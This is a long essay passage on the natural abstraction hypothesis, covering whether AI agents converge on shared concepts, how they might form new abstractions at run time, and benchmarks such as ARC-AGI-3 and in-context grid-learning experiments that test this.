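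### Is the claim true by definition?

If "natural" means "whatever capable agents pick up", then capable agents can pick up any natural abstraction by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Whenever an agent failed to learn a concept, a defender of the claim could say that the concept wasn't natural or that the agent wasn't capable enough.

Harwood similarly complained in *Abstractions are not Natural* that the hypothesis is close to trivial. He challenged its defenders to name an abstraction that would survive any change in an agent's senses, goals or constraints, and offered to design a system that lacked whichever one they named.

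Defining natural abstractions by properties of the environment avoids this problem. Wentworth does this in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he defines abstraction as information relevant "far away", which leaves convergence as a separate claim. On AXRP, he paired this definition with a theorem that only information preserved almost perfectly along the way can remain relevant at a great distance. Filan asked about a house with an antenna that transmits *The Simpsons* in one direction. Wentworth replied that everything in the beam would share the information in the episode, so the episode would be a natural abstraction there but not elsewhere.

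Natural latents give an even clearer test, at least in principle. A researcher who knows the probabilities for two sets of observations can check whether a latent satisfies mediation and redundancy without knowing anything about the agents. The researcher can then test whether an agent learns that latent, and may find that it doesn't.

An independent definition can give surprising results. If the owner of a flat labels it by tossing a coin, the label is not natural while it exists only in the owner's head. But if the owner paints it on the door and writes it in a register, it becomes a natural latent between the door and the register, because the label can be read from either and nothing else connects them. Wentworth has accepted similar cases. He said that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential agents use it. He also said that much of a tree's DNA would stop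 being a natural abstraction if that tree were the last one left after the Earth's destruction, because the DNA would no longer help to predict anything far away.

General intelligence, as the term is used in this debate, already includes much of what Wentworth wants to show. A fair test would therefore measure an agent's intelligence by its success at some tasks, then check whether it can learn natural abstractions those tasks didn't require.

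### Do different networks converge?

Researchers have mostly looked for convergence in trained networks. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that networks already seemed to converge to a large degree by default. They mentioned that researchers have found many recognisable human concepts inside networks, and that engineers have succeeded in merging separate networks. They also cited Huh and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that networks with different training data and objectives are moving towards a shared model of reality.

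The 2026 critic agreed that current networks converge but thought the simpler explanation was that nearly all of them learn from photographs, text and computer code made by people, and tend to favour similar kinds of simple solution. The strongest evidence from image networks concerns detectors for edges and curves, which are efficient for almost any task involving pictures. The evidence for more complex concepts, such as "dog" or "tree", is weaker. Some units in these networks respond to odd combinations, such as cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

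A defender could reply that training on more varied data should make the results less dependent on any one source. The critic answered that even all human datasets combined would still describe the world as human instruments record it. The critic's point matters less to the question of whether AI systems will share concepts with people, since developers will probably keep using human data.

So Wentworth and this critic agree that networks have converged to some extent, but disagree about the cause. How much convergence researchers find also depends on how they measure similarity. Two networks might place the same pictures closest together but arrange everything else differently, so a high score on one measure doesn't show that they have the same concept of a dog.

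This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of goals either. To do that, researchers would need to give several agents the same senses and environment, train them to pursue very different goals that all reward general capabilities, and compare the concepts they form.

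## How an agent forms a new abstraction after training, and what limits it

One January, the AI that manages the block of flats gets complaints that the radiators in flats 3, 9 and 15 have gone cold. Each floor has six flats, so these three are directly above one another. The AI has no concept for anything they share, but a hidden cause would explain why their radiators failed together, so it supposes one exists and calls it "column 3". The boiler is running but the radiators are at 17°C, so it infers that column 3 is probably blocked. It predicts that flat 21, whose tenant is away and hasn't complained, is cold too, and that flat 4 is warm. It checks both predictions and they are right, so it keeps the concept. In March, when a stain appears on the ceiling of flat 9, the AI looks for a leak in column 3.

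The AI noticed a regularity, posited a hidden variable, estimated its value, tested the resulting predictions, and stored the variable for later use. Wentworth's argument requires that a generally intelligent agent can do this for almost any natural abstraction it turns out to need. The agent can fail at any of these steps, for example because its senses don't register the regularity or because it has no way to represent the hidden variable.

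### Finding a variable and knowing its value

In the comments under his conversation with Soto, Wentworth distinguished realising that a variable exists from knowing its value. His example was the consensus genome of a tree species, the DNA sequence typical of its members. People could work out that something like it existed long before they could read it, because something had to carry the information that made the trees so similar and able to interbreed. Biologists eventually identified DNA as the carrier, but Wentworth noted that most of a century then passed before anyone knew the sequence.

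The concept was useful in the meantime. Another commenter mentioned the whitebark pine, which grows as a sprawling shrub in harsh places high in the mountains and as an upright tree in milder ones. Someone who classified plants by shape might take these for two species, but anyone who suspected a hidden inherited variable could sow the shrubs' seeds in a valley and see whether upright trees came up, without knowing any of the sequence.

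Finding a variable's value is often much easier than discovering the variable itself. A driver who already has the concept of tyre pressure can measure it with a gauge in a few seconds. An AI that fills in values for variables it learned in training is therefore doing much less than Wentworth's claim requires.

### Instruments

A warm wall and a cold wall look the same from across the street. The view contains no information about which is which, so thinking about it for longer won't help. Soto's thermal camera turns infrared light into visible colours, so an observer can tell the walls apart without better eyesight.

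William Herschel discovered infrared light in a similar way in 1800, when he held a thermometer just beyond the red end of a spectrum, where he could see nothing, and it warmed up. Radio waves are more like the genome, because physicists had the concept before they had a detector. James Clerk Maxwell's theory implied in the 1860s that electromagnetic waves could exist far outside the visible range, and Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves about twenty years later.

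Harwood gave a simpler case in *Abstractions are not Natural*. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first may form the concept "blue". But the second could acquire it by holding a piece of blue glass in front of its lens. Blue objects would stay bright and red ones would go dark, so the system could tell apart objects that had looked the same shade of grey.

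A commenter on Harwood's essay pointed out that deaf-blind people can use the same abstractions as other people, and gave the example of Tadoma, a way of following speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. This shows that very different senses can support the same concepts. It is weaker evidence about discovering concepts, because people who learn Tadoma have teachers who already know the language.

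An instrument works only if some physical process connects the hidden quantity to something the agent can sense. The agent must also be able to build the instrument or persuade someone else to. A system that can only read and reply to text may know which thermometer reading it needs and still have no way to get it.

### Learning to learn

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explained how training can produce a system that keeps learning after its parameters stop changing. Their method is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn:

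1. The trainers pick a task at random, such as predicting the tosses of a coin with a particular bias.
2. The task generates a sequence of observations. The network predicts each one from those before it, using a memory that it updates as it goes.
3. The network pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.
4. The trainers adjust the parameters to reduce the penalty, clear the memory and pick another task.

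Nobody tells the network which task it has been given. It can reduce the penalty only by using the early observations to work out what kind of sequence it is seeing. Ortega and colleagues showed that the best possible predictor satisfies

P(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × P(next | task, past)

where the sum runs over all the tasks. This is how a Bayesian learner makes predictions. Such a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Here the hypotheses are the training tasks, and the prior for each is how often it came up in training.

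If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). After seven heads in ten tosses, the estimate is 8/12, or about 67%. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The pattern closely resembled the one the theory predicts, in which heads followed by tails leads to the same state as tails followed by heads. The network had learned to keep count of heads and tails without being told to.

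*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. The trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesian agents, and their internal computations were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other. In a bandit task, an agent has to try an option to find out what it pays, so these agents had learned how to gather evidence as well as interpret it.

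Developers might produce this ability without intending to. Ortega and colleagues described an agent with limited memory that learns from one very long stream of data. It must keep returning to some of the same memory states, and each stretch between returns can act as a separate task. So even an AI trained on one long task, as a squiggle maximiser might be, could learn how to learn. Ortega and colleagues warned that developers couldn't easily control what such a system learned.

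### A pattern the learner can never find

Suppose a system trained in this way has to predict each night whether the lamp in a stairwell will be on. In most of its training buildings, someone switches the lamp on or off at random. In the rest, the lamp repeats the pattern on, off, off. After training, the system moves to a building where the lamp follows this pattern. The table shows how confident an ideal Bayesian learner would be that the lamp follows the pattern.

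| Nights observed | Pattern in 1 in 10 training buildings | Pattern in 1 in a million | Pattern in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 5 | 78% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 51% | 0% |
| 30 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 0% |

The pattern predicts every night correctly, while random switching gives each night's result only an even chance, so each night doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. Doubling makes up for a low prior quickly. A learner that met the pattern in one building in a million needs only about 17 more nights than one that met it in one in ten. But if the pattern never came up in training, its prior is zero and doubling leaves it at zero, so the learner will go on treating the lamp as random however many years it watches.

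Not knowing the task in advance adds at most −log₂(the task's prior) bits to the learner's penalty, however long the sequence is. This limit is about 3.3 bits for a prior of one in ten and 20 bits for one in a million, but there is no limit if the prior is zero.

These results describe an ideal learner. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a trained network to match it. Some setting of the network's parameters must produce the ideal predictions, and training must find that setting. A real network may also do better than the table suggests. If it had trained on repeating patterns of two, four and five nights, it might recognise one of three nights. That would depend on how it generalised, which the Bayesian formula doesn't determine.

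The set of training tasks also affects whether the learner finds new variables at run time or only new values. If it trained on coins with different biases, it already has the concept of bias and only has to estimate it for each new coin. If it trained on lamps, some with timers and some without, it can discover at run time that a particular lamp has a timer. But a timer was already among its hypotheses, so someone could still object that training supplied the concept.

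### A prior that leaves nothing out

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, avoids this objection by starting with every pattern that a computer program can generate. A program l bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting, called a universal prior, gives simple patterns like on, off, off a fairly large weight and gives every computable pattern a weight above zero.

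A learner with this prior could eventually learn to predict any computable environment. Its total error, over an unlimited number of predictions, would be at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for that environment. This goes further than Wentworth's claim, because it covers unnatural regularities too.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will. But *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes an attempt to approximate the method by training networks on data from universal Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. The results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data.

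A predictor that only approximates the ideal can make much larger errors in environments with a low prior weight. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose average penalty in training is at most η bits higher than the ideal. In an environment with prior weight w, the ideal predictor's total error is at most proportional to log(1/w), but the approximation can add an error of about η/w. If w is one in a million and η is 0.01, log₂(1/w) is about 20 and η/w is 10,000.

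Suppose that one training sequence in a million begins in a particular way, and that a network guesses at random for the next 10,000 steps whenever it sees this beginning. Its average penalty rises by at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits, so its trainers might never notice. But in an environment that always begins this way, the network would be useless for 10,000 steps.

With a universal prior, each extra bit in an environment's shortest program doubles this potential error. Li and Teng proved that some approximations do this badly in infinitely many environments. The extra error averaged over the training mixture, however, is only proportional to η. Li and Teng suggest this difference helps explain why language models can score very well on average and still fail in rare situations. An abstraction that matters only to an alien goal would probably be rare in training, so the theory's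 guarantees are weakest for the cases that worried Soto, though it doesn't show that a trained network would fail in them.

### Data, computation and memory

An agent can have too little evidence to identify the right hypothesis, even if its prior includes it. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one takes about 10,000 tosses. If legionnaires' disease affected one tenant every ten years, the building's AI might need many decades of its own records to learn the cause. Experiments can provide evidence faster, but nobody would let the AI infect tenants to test a hypothesis.

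Computation limits how many explanations the agent can consider. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible strings of 100 bits, so an agent could not practically try them all as programs. Meta-learning does much of the search in advance, during training, which Ortega and colleagues acknowledge can take a great deal of computation. The trained network can then respond quickly to situations like those it trained on, but it may have to search for explanations of anything else at run time.

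Memory is a problem unless the agent can treat different histories as the same. A hundred coin tosses can produce about 10³⁰ sequences, but an agent that needs only the number of heads has to distinguish 101 cases. Ortega and colleagues point out that if every difference between histories matters, the number of cases grows exponentially with their length. A good summary therefore reduces the resources needed for further learning.

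Networks that start from different random parameters can learn to make the same predictions while organising their memories differently, so researchers who have found a concept in one network may have to search for it again in another.

A new abstraction also has to last. In Ortega and colleagues' method, clearing the memory erases whatever the network learned about the current task. Similarly, the building's AI would have to rediscover column 3 every morning if it couldn't keep notes overnight.

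### Understanding another agent's concept

Wentworth told Soto that he could probably understand an AI's squiggle abstraction once he paid attention to it. A commenter under their conversation objected that Wentworth had conflated the ability to form a concept that summarises observations with the ability to work out what another agent's concept implies about the world. The commenter argued that having the first ability doesn't guarantee having the second.

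A concept may be hard to learn because it depends on others that the learner lacks. Someone from a society without money can't understand "overdraft" until they understand accounts, debts and banks, and each of those depends on further concepts. If every concept depended on three unfamiliar ones, down through four levels, the learner would have to acquire 120 other concepts first. The commenter thought an agent with limited resources might not be able to learn them all, even if every one was natural.

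The commenter also argued that an agent's own purposes guide its learning from the world, because they determine what it observes and which summaries it needs. Someone trying to understand another agent's concept doesn't know what purpose the concept serves, and the range of possible purposes is vast.

The commenter argues that the box of gas is an unusually easy case. A gas has only one natural set of summaries, with no useful intermediate levels of detail, so nearly every goal leads to pressure, volume and temperature. Most real situations have a huge number of equally valid natural abstractions at many levels of detail, and a limited agent learns only the few that help with its goals. Two agents with the same capacity to learn could therefore end up with different concepts because they pursued different instrumental goals.

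This matters for Wentworth's plan to align an AI by redirecting its search. The commenter suggested that researchers first need to identify the search's current target, so that they know what to overwrite and can check that they haven't broken anything else. The commenter was less worried about whether an AI could understand people, because it would learn a concept like "kosher animal" if predicting people's behaviour was important enough, even if few minds might arrive at that concept unprompted.

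The commenter is right that the two abilities differ, but researchers who can look inside an AI can show it thousands of situations and record when a concept becomes active, which turns part of the problem back into learning from observations. A botanist could similarly learn an unfamiliar category of plants from a device that beeped whenever it detected one. This would help much less if recognising the pattern required several other concepts that the researchers lacked. People do learn concepts that build on many others in subjects like particle physics, but it takes them years, and textbooks introduce the concepts in a sensible order.

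### Is generality a threshold?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He compared general intelligence to Turing completeness. Given enough time and memory, a Turing-complete computer can run any program that any other computer can, but a computer that falls just short of Turing completeness can't run all of them.

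Ruthenis believed that people are general in this sense, able to form a concept of almost anything and then reason about it by its own rules, as an economist does after grouping thousands of traders into a market. Some systems are too complicated for a brain to hold, but he considered this a difference of degree, which pen and paper can reduce. If he is right, unfamiliar concepts built on one another can slow a person's understanding but never completely prevent it.

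Ruthenis doubted that the language models of around early 2023 had this ability. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 could work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although that name was almost certainly not in its training data. He thought it did so by putting a new name and number into a structure it had learned in training. He suggested that models handle much more abstract problems in the same way and can't create new structures for themselves. He admitted that this was hard to test from outside, because a game that seems new may be a mixture of games the model learned in training. Researchers have since tried to design tests that rule out this possibility.

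A commenter under his post replied that there may be a threshold, but that it could be so low that AI systems crossed it decades ago. Very simple systems can be Turing complete, including some computers with a single type of instruction and Rule 110, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. But being able to run any program doesn't make it easier to find a useful one. The commenter thought that most of the work is accumulating good concepts and methods, and that people surpassed other animals because language let them share and build on what they had learned. AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with every computable model of its environment, is fully general in theory, but the commenter said that attempts to approximate it had improved results much less than other advances in AI had.

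Ruthenis answered that if people didn't have general intelligence, some animals would succeed through plans that no human could understand. For example, an octopus might reliably get food through a series of actions that nobody could ever explain. The commenter replied that much of nature did baffle people at first, and that they came to understand it by accumulating knowledge and building better tools.

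Ruthenis then asked readers to imagine forgetting everything about noughts and crosses, hearing the rules again and having an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. He expected that most people would win easily without learning by trial and error. The rules alone show that the centre square is on four of the eight winning lines, each corner is on three, and each other square is on two. For Ruthenis, general intelligence is the ability to plan with a newly formed concept straight away, as this player does.

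The example shows that people can plan with a new concept before they have used it, but not that this requires a special mechanism, because the player already knows how to count and what a line is. The commenter argued that animals can't learn from a description of the rules because they lack language, and that this doesn't prove they lack some general algorithm. The commenter and Ruthenis didn't persuade each other, and Ruthenis suggested that they might need mathematical theories and experiments to make progress.

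Even if there is a threshold, crossing it doesn't determine how fast an agent learns, and an agent often needs a new abstraction by a deadline. The building's AI could be general in Ruthenis's sense and still take ten years to form the concept of legionnaires' disease, which would be too slow to protect the tenants.

### The price of full generality

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren (2023) argued that real systems will usually stop well short of full generality because it requires too many resources. In the forum version, he distinguished between being able to build an AI for any goal and building a single AI that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. His argument concerns only the second case.

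The most flexible design keeps the world model, the planner and the goal separate, so developers can replace the goal without changing the rest. But planning from scratch at every step takes a huge amount of computation, so developers often train a policy that maps situations directly to actions. This takes much less computation, but the policy may work badly for any other goal. Developers can reduce computation further by letting the system learn only what its current goal requires. Beren wrote that the system can't then recover the information it ignored.

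That is true of information that is no longer available, but an agent with working senses can often look again. The building's AI could ignore the layout of the pipes for years and still learn it when the radiators went cold. It would be a more serious problem if training on a narrow task never developed the AI's ability to learn at run time.

Beren based his argument partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. That average includes worlds without any regularities, where learning is impossible. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the real world has a limited set of regularities that help with many tasks, and an agent could learn those with far fewer resources than it would need to prepare for everything. Beren left open how much efficiency a system has to give up for each gain in generality.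 He expected the answer to influence whether the future contains a few general AIs or very many specialised ones.

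## Tests of whether AI systems learn unfamiliar abstractions at run time

Suppose the owner of the block of flats wants proof that the AI formed the concept "column 3" that January. If plumbing manuals in its training data described vertical pipes, it may only have remembered the concept. If a caretaker's message mentioned a blocked column, the AI had help. If it sends someone to check every flat whenever a radiator fails, it would have found the cold radiator in flat 21 without the concept.

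A good test of learning at run time therefore has to meet three requirements:

- The abstraction was absent from the system's training.
- No instruction names the abstraction.
- The system can succeed only by using the abstraction.

The first requirement is the hardest to check, because outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data. It is also a matter of degree, since any new concept has some familiar parts.

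### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how efficiently AI systems learn something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo its last move, though not every game offers all of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

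The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, shapes can rotate and some objects pursue goals. Each game combines several rules. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

The instructions to an AI system contain only "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and an explanation of how to reply. The system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, much like the players in Wentworth's game who learn the winning conditions late.

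ARC Prize counts the actions a system takes, not how long it thinks. The score for each completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap that allows only a little extra credit for beating the human figure. That figure is roughly the median for first-time players who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. One that takes five times as many scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at about that point. Later levels count for more.

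Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all.

The best scores rose quickly in 2026. These are for 55 games that ARC Prize keeps back for testing commercial models:

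| Date | System | Memory features from the model's developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | No | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | No | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | 99.9% |

The March score comes from the paper's April revision. ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best of the ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On that baseline, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. The revised paper uses the easier baseline, which puts Opus 4.6 first.

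EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting Astra's two scores on 28 October. Other researchers use the 25 public games. *Schema* (2026), for example, uses them to test an agent that learns about unknown environments by writing programs. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because developers can study those games in advance. It has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

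### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and determines what information the model keeps between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and shortens long conversations so they still fit in the model's input.

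These features made a large difference. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. In the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning effort.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role, because the Provider Adapter preserves Astra's work without supplying the rules of any game, so Astra still has to discover them.

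The higher score shows that Astra can work out the rules and use them when it keeps a fuller record of its reasoning. The lower score shows how well it performs when it has to decide what to write down. Some of the difference probably comes from poor notes rather than an inability to form the concepts. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter result is more relevant to Wentworth's claim about what an agent can learn, because a deployed agent could have the same memory features.

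OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official test put its models at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with similar memory features. That is almost five times its official score, but OpenAI claimed only a threefold increase, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

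François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, but that harnesses designed for the benchmark were not. The distinction matters because a harness designed for the benchmark may help with only some of its games. In an earlier experiment, a harness that Duke University researchers had built using a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

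### Are the rules really new?

ARC-AGI-3 meets the second requirement, because nobody tells the system the rules or the objective. It also comes close to meeting the third. Apart from some tutorial levels, a player pressing buttons at random should complete a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. A more systematic search can do better, and the winner of a preview competition scored 12.58% with a network that learned which actions would change the picture. But search usually takes many actions, and in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

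Astra's notes also suggest that it uses concepts specific to each game. In one game it planned with the shorthand "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of particular colours. A third harness let Astra run its own code, and there it wrote a program to find its way through a maze. It then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The building's AI discovered column 3 in much the same way.

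It is less certain that the test meets the first requirement. ARC Prize tries to make every game different from the others and from existing video games, so the private games are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data, but similar games might have been. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours those benchmarks use, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmarks nor the colours.

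The evidence of the same problem with ARC-AGI-3 is weaker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on similar games, though they can't show what data Anthropic used.

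Even if Astra had practice of this kind, its results would still be informative, because it had to find out which rules applied in each game and how they worked together. But a learner that has met many similar rules begins with a useful prior, so its success is weaker evidence that it could learn a completely unfamiliar kind of rule. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

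### Turning words into a map

A high score doesn't show what changed inside the model. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, looked for such changes in language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They placed common words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a square grid, then generated a sequence by repeatedly moving from the current word to a random neighbour. The model saw only this sequence and had to predict the next word, which could be any neighbour of the current one.

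To do this well without memorising every pair, the model needs something like a map. Park and colleagues examined its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. Early in the walk, the activations mostly reflected the words' ordinary meanings. Later, neighbouring words on the grid came to have similar activations, and a two-dimensional plot of the activations looked like the grid. The model's parameters didn't change, so this reorganisation happened at run time.

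To measure it, they added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here, hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E fell as the walk continued and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

With more text, accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. Larger grids needed more text to reach this turning point, following a power law. In a later study of four other models, the map was usually clearest within the first 1,500 steps.

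The new map didn't always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two strongest patterns in the activations still showed the normal order, and the next two showed the scrambled ring. Even so, with enough text, the model followed the new order.

The map also affected the model's predictions, at least partly. Park and colleagues changed a word's activation to match another word's position on the map. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change.

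A model could eventually do well at this task by copying. If each word on a 25-word grid were equally likely to appear at every step, the model would have seen roughly 98% of them after about 100 words, so it could often repeat whatever followed the current word last time. Park and colleagues found that simple copying didn't explain how Llama's accuracy rose. But once a model has seen every pair of neighbours, it can be perfectly accurate without a map of the grid. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which repeats the task with other models, also plots when copying becomes possible.

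### Having a map and using it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use the map for something else. They first confirmed that the map formed in four openly available models, OLMo 2 13B and three from Google's Gemma 3 family. They then put the walk in the user's message and asked the model to reply with the next word, so a few formatting symbols separated the walk from the answer. The models did much worse than when they continued the walk directly, although their maps were just as good.

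In a second test, the models saw pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "the second word is two squares below the first", and had to apply the rule to a new word. They weren't told the rule or the layout. Words two squares apart never follow each other in the walk, so copying a pair of neighboring words from the walk wouldn't help.

The openly available models got about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid, and generally less on larger ones. Some exceeded 75% when Lepori and colleagues gave them each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The models' activations also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the maps were largely "inert", meaning the models had formed them but couldn't use them for new tasks.

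They also tested four models that reason in text before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they had the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, and given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the newest systems probably don't have such a general difficulty using what they have just learned.

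The random layout can't have been in any model's training data, and no instruction described it, but the models had surely already learned what a grid is. They were inferring the value of a familiar variable, like someone who knows that trees have a genome and only has to read the sequence. The original task partly fails the third requirement, because of copying. The two-square rule meets it much better, and the openly available models mostly failed on that rule.

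### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied whether accurate prediction leads a model to a deeper abstraction. They trained a fairly small network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its only input was positions, and it learned to predict them almost perfectly, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

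Newton explained such orbits with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this by training it a little further on the true force at 1% of the points on orbits from our solar system. They then had it predict the force at the remaining points. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that was given the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities made good predictions from the same amount of data.

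They then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used software to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The software recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of the method that was given the masses, positions and velocities.

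The network may never have needed the concept of force. A planet in these simulations follows an ellipse, and its own mass has almost no effect on its path. Johannes Kepler described such ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses matter, and got nearly the same result. But even there, a network could predict positions from the shape of an orbit without calculating a force.

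Vafa and colleagues' results for the board game Othello support this explanation. Networks trained to predict the next move nearly always chose legal ones. When the networks were trained further to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned the distinctions their task required and missed others, which the theory of state abstraction allows when there is a single fixed goal.

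The orbit test meets the first requirement better than the other two tests, because the network had never seen a mass or a force. It doesn't meet the second, because the examples gave the network values of the quantity it was supposed to discover. It meets the third for the force predictions but not for the original task. The further training also changed the network's parameters, so this wasn't strictly learning at run time. Wentworth's claim doesn't apply to the network anyway, because it was a narrow predictor. Still, the result shows that a system can predict its data almost perfectly without acquiring the abstraction a physicist would use to explain them.

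### An experiment that varies the goal

None of these tests varies the agent's final goal. ARC Prize tells every system to win, Park and colleagues had every model predict the next word, and Vafa and colleagues trained their network to predict positions. The objective changes between ARC-AGI-3 games, but that is a proximate goal. Astra's score shows that one system, trained towards whatever goals OpenAI chose, can learn new rules, but not that an equally capable squiggle maximiser could learn the same ones.

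Testing whether agents can learn unfamiliar abstractions at run time, and whether that ability depends on their goals, would require agents that differ in little besides their goals. Researchers could train them from scratch in a simulated world, with the same senses, type of network and amount of computation. The goal might be tall towers for one group, full ponds for another, and grains of sand in a squiggly pattern for a third. Each goal would have an easy version, such as drawing one squiggle on a clear table, and an ambitious version that took a long time and involved many unforeseen problems. Having both versions would let researchers separate the effects of a goal's content from those of its difficulty.

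After training, the researchers would fix the agents' parameters but let them keep their memories. They would then add something the training world never contained, such as hidden families of stones, where heating one stone warms the whole family and wetting one makes the whole family damp. An agent could work out the families from either heat or damp, and someone who already knew the families would learn nothing more about damp from the heat. Family membership would therefore be a natural latent, which the researchers could establish without looking at the agents.

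Each agent would have to warm a stone in a locked room by heating a related stone outside. To rule out copying, the agent would have seen dampness spread between those two stones, but never heat. To give it a reason to try, the researchers would reward it with whatever it valued, such as squiggles for the squiggle agent. They would count how many experiments each agent needed before it succeeded reliably.

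| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Agents with ambitious goals all learn about equally fast, and faster than those with easy goals | Wentworth is right that difficulty matters more than content |
| Agents with ambitious goals learn at very different speeds, depending on what they want | Goal content limits what an agent can easily learn |
| No agent learns | The agents weren't general enough to test the claim |

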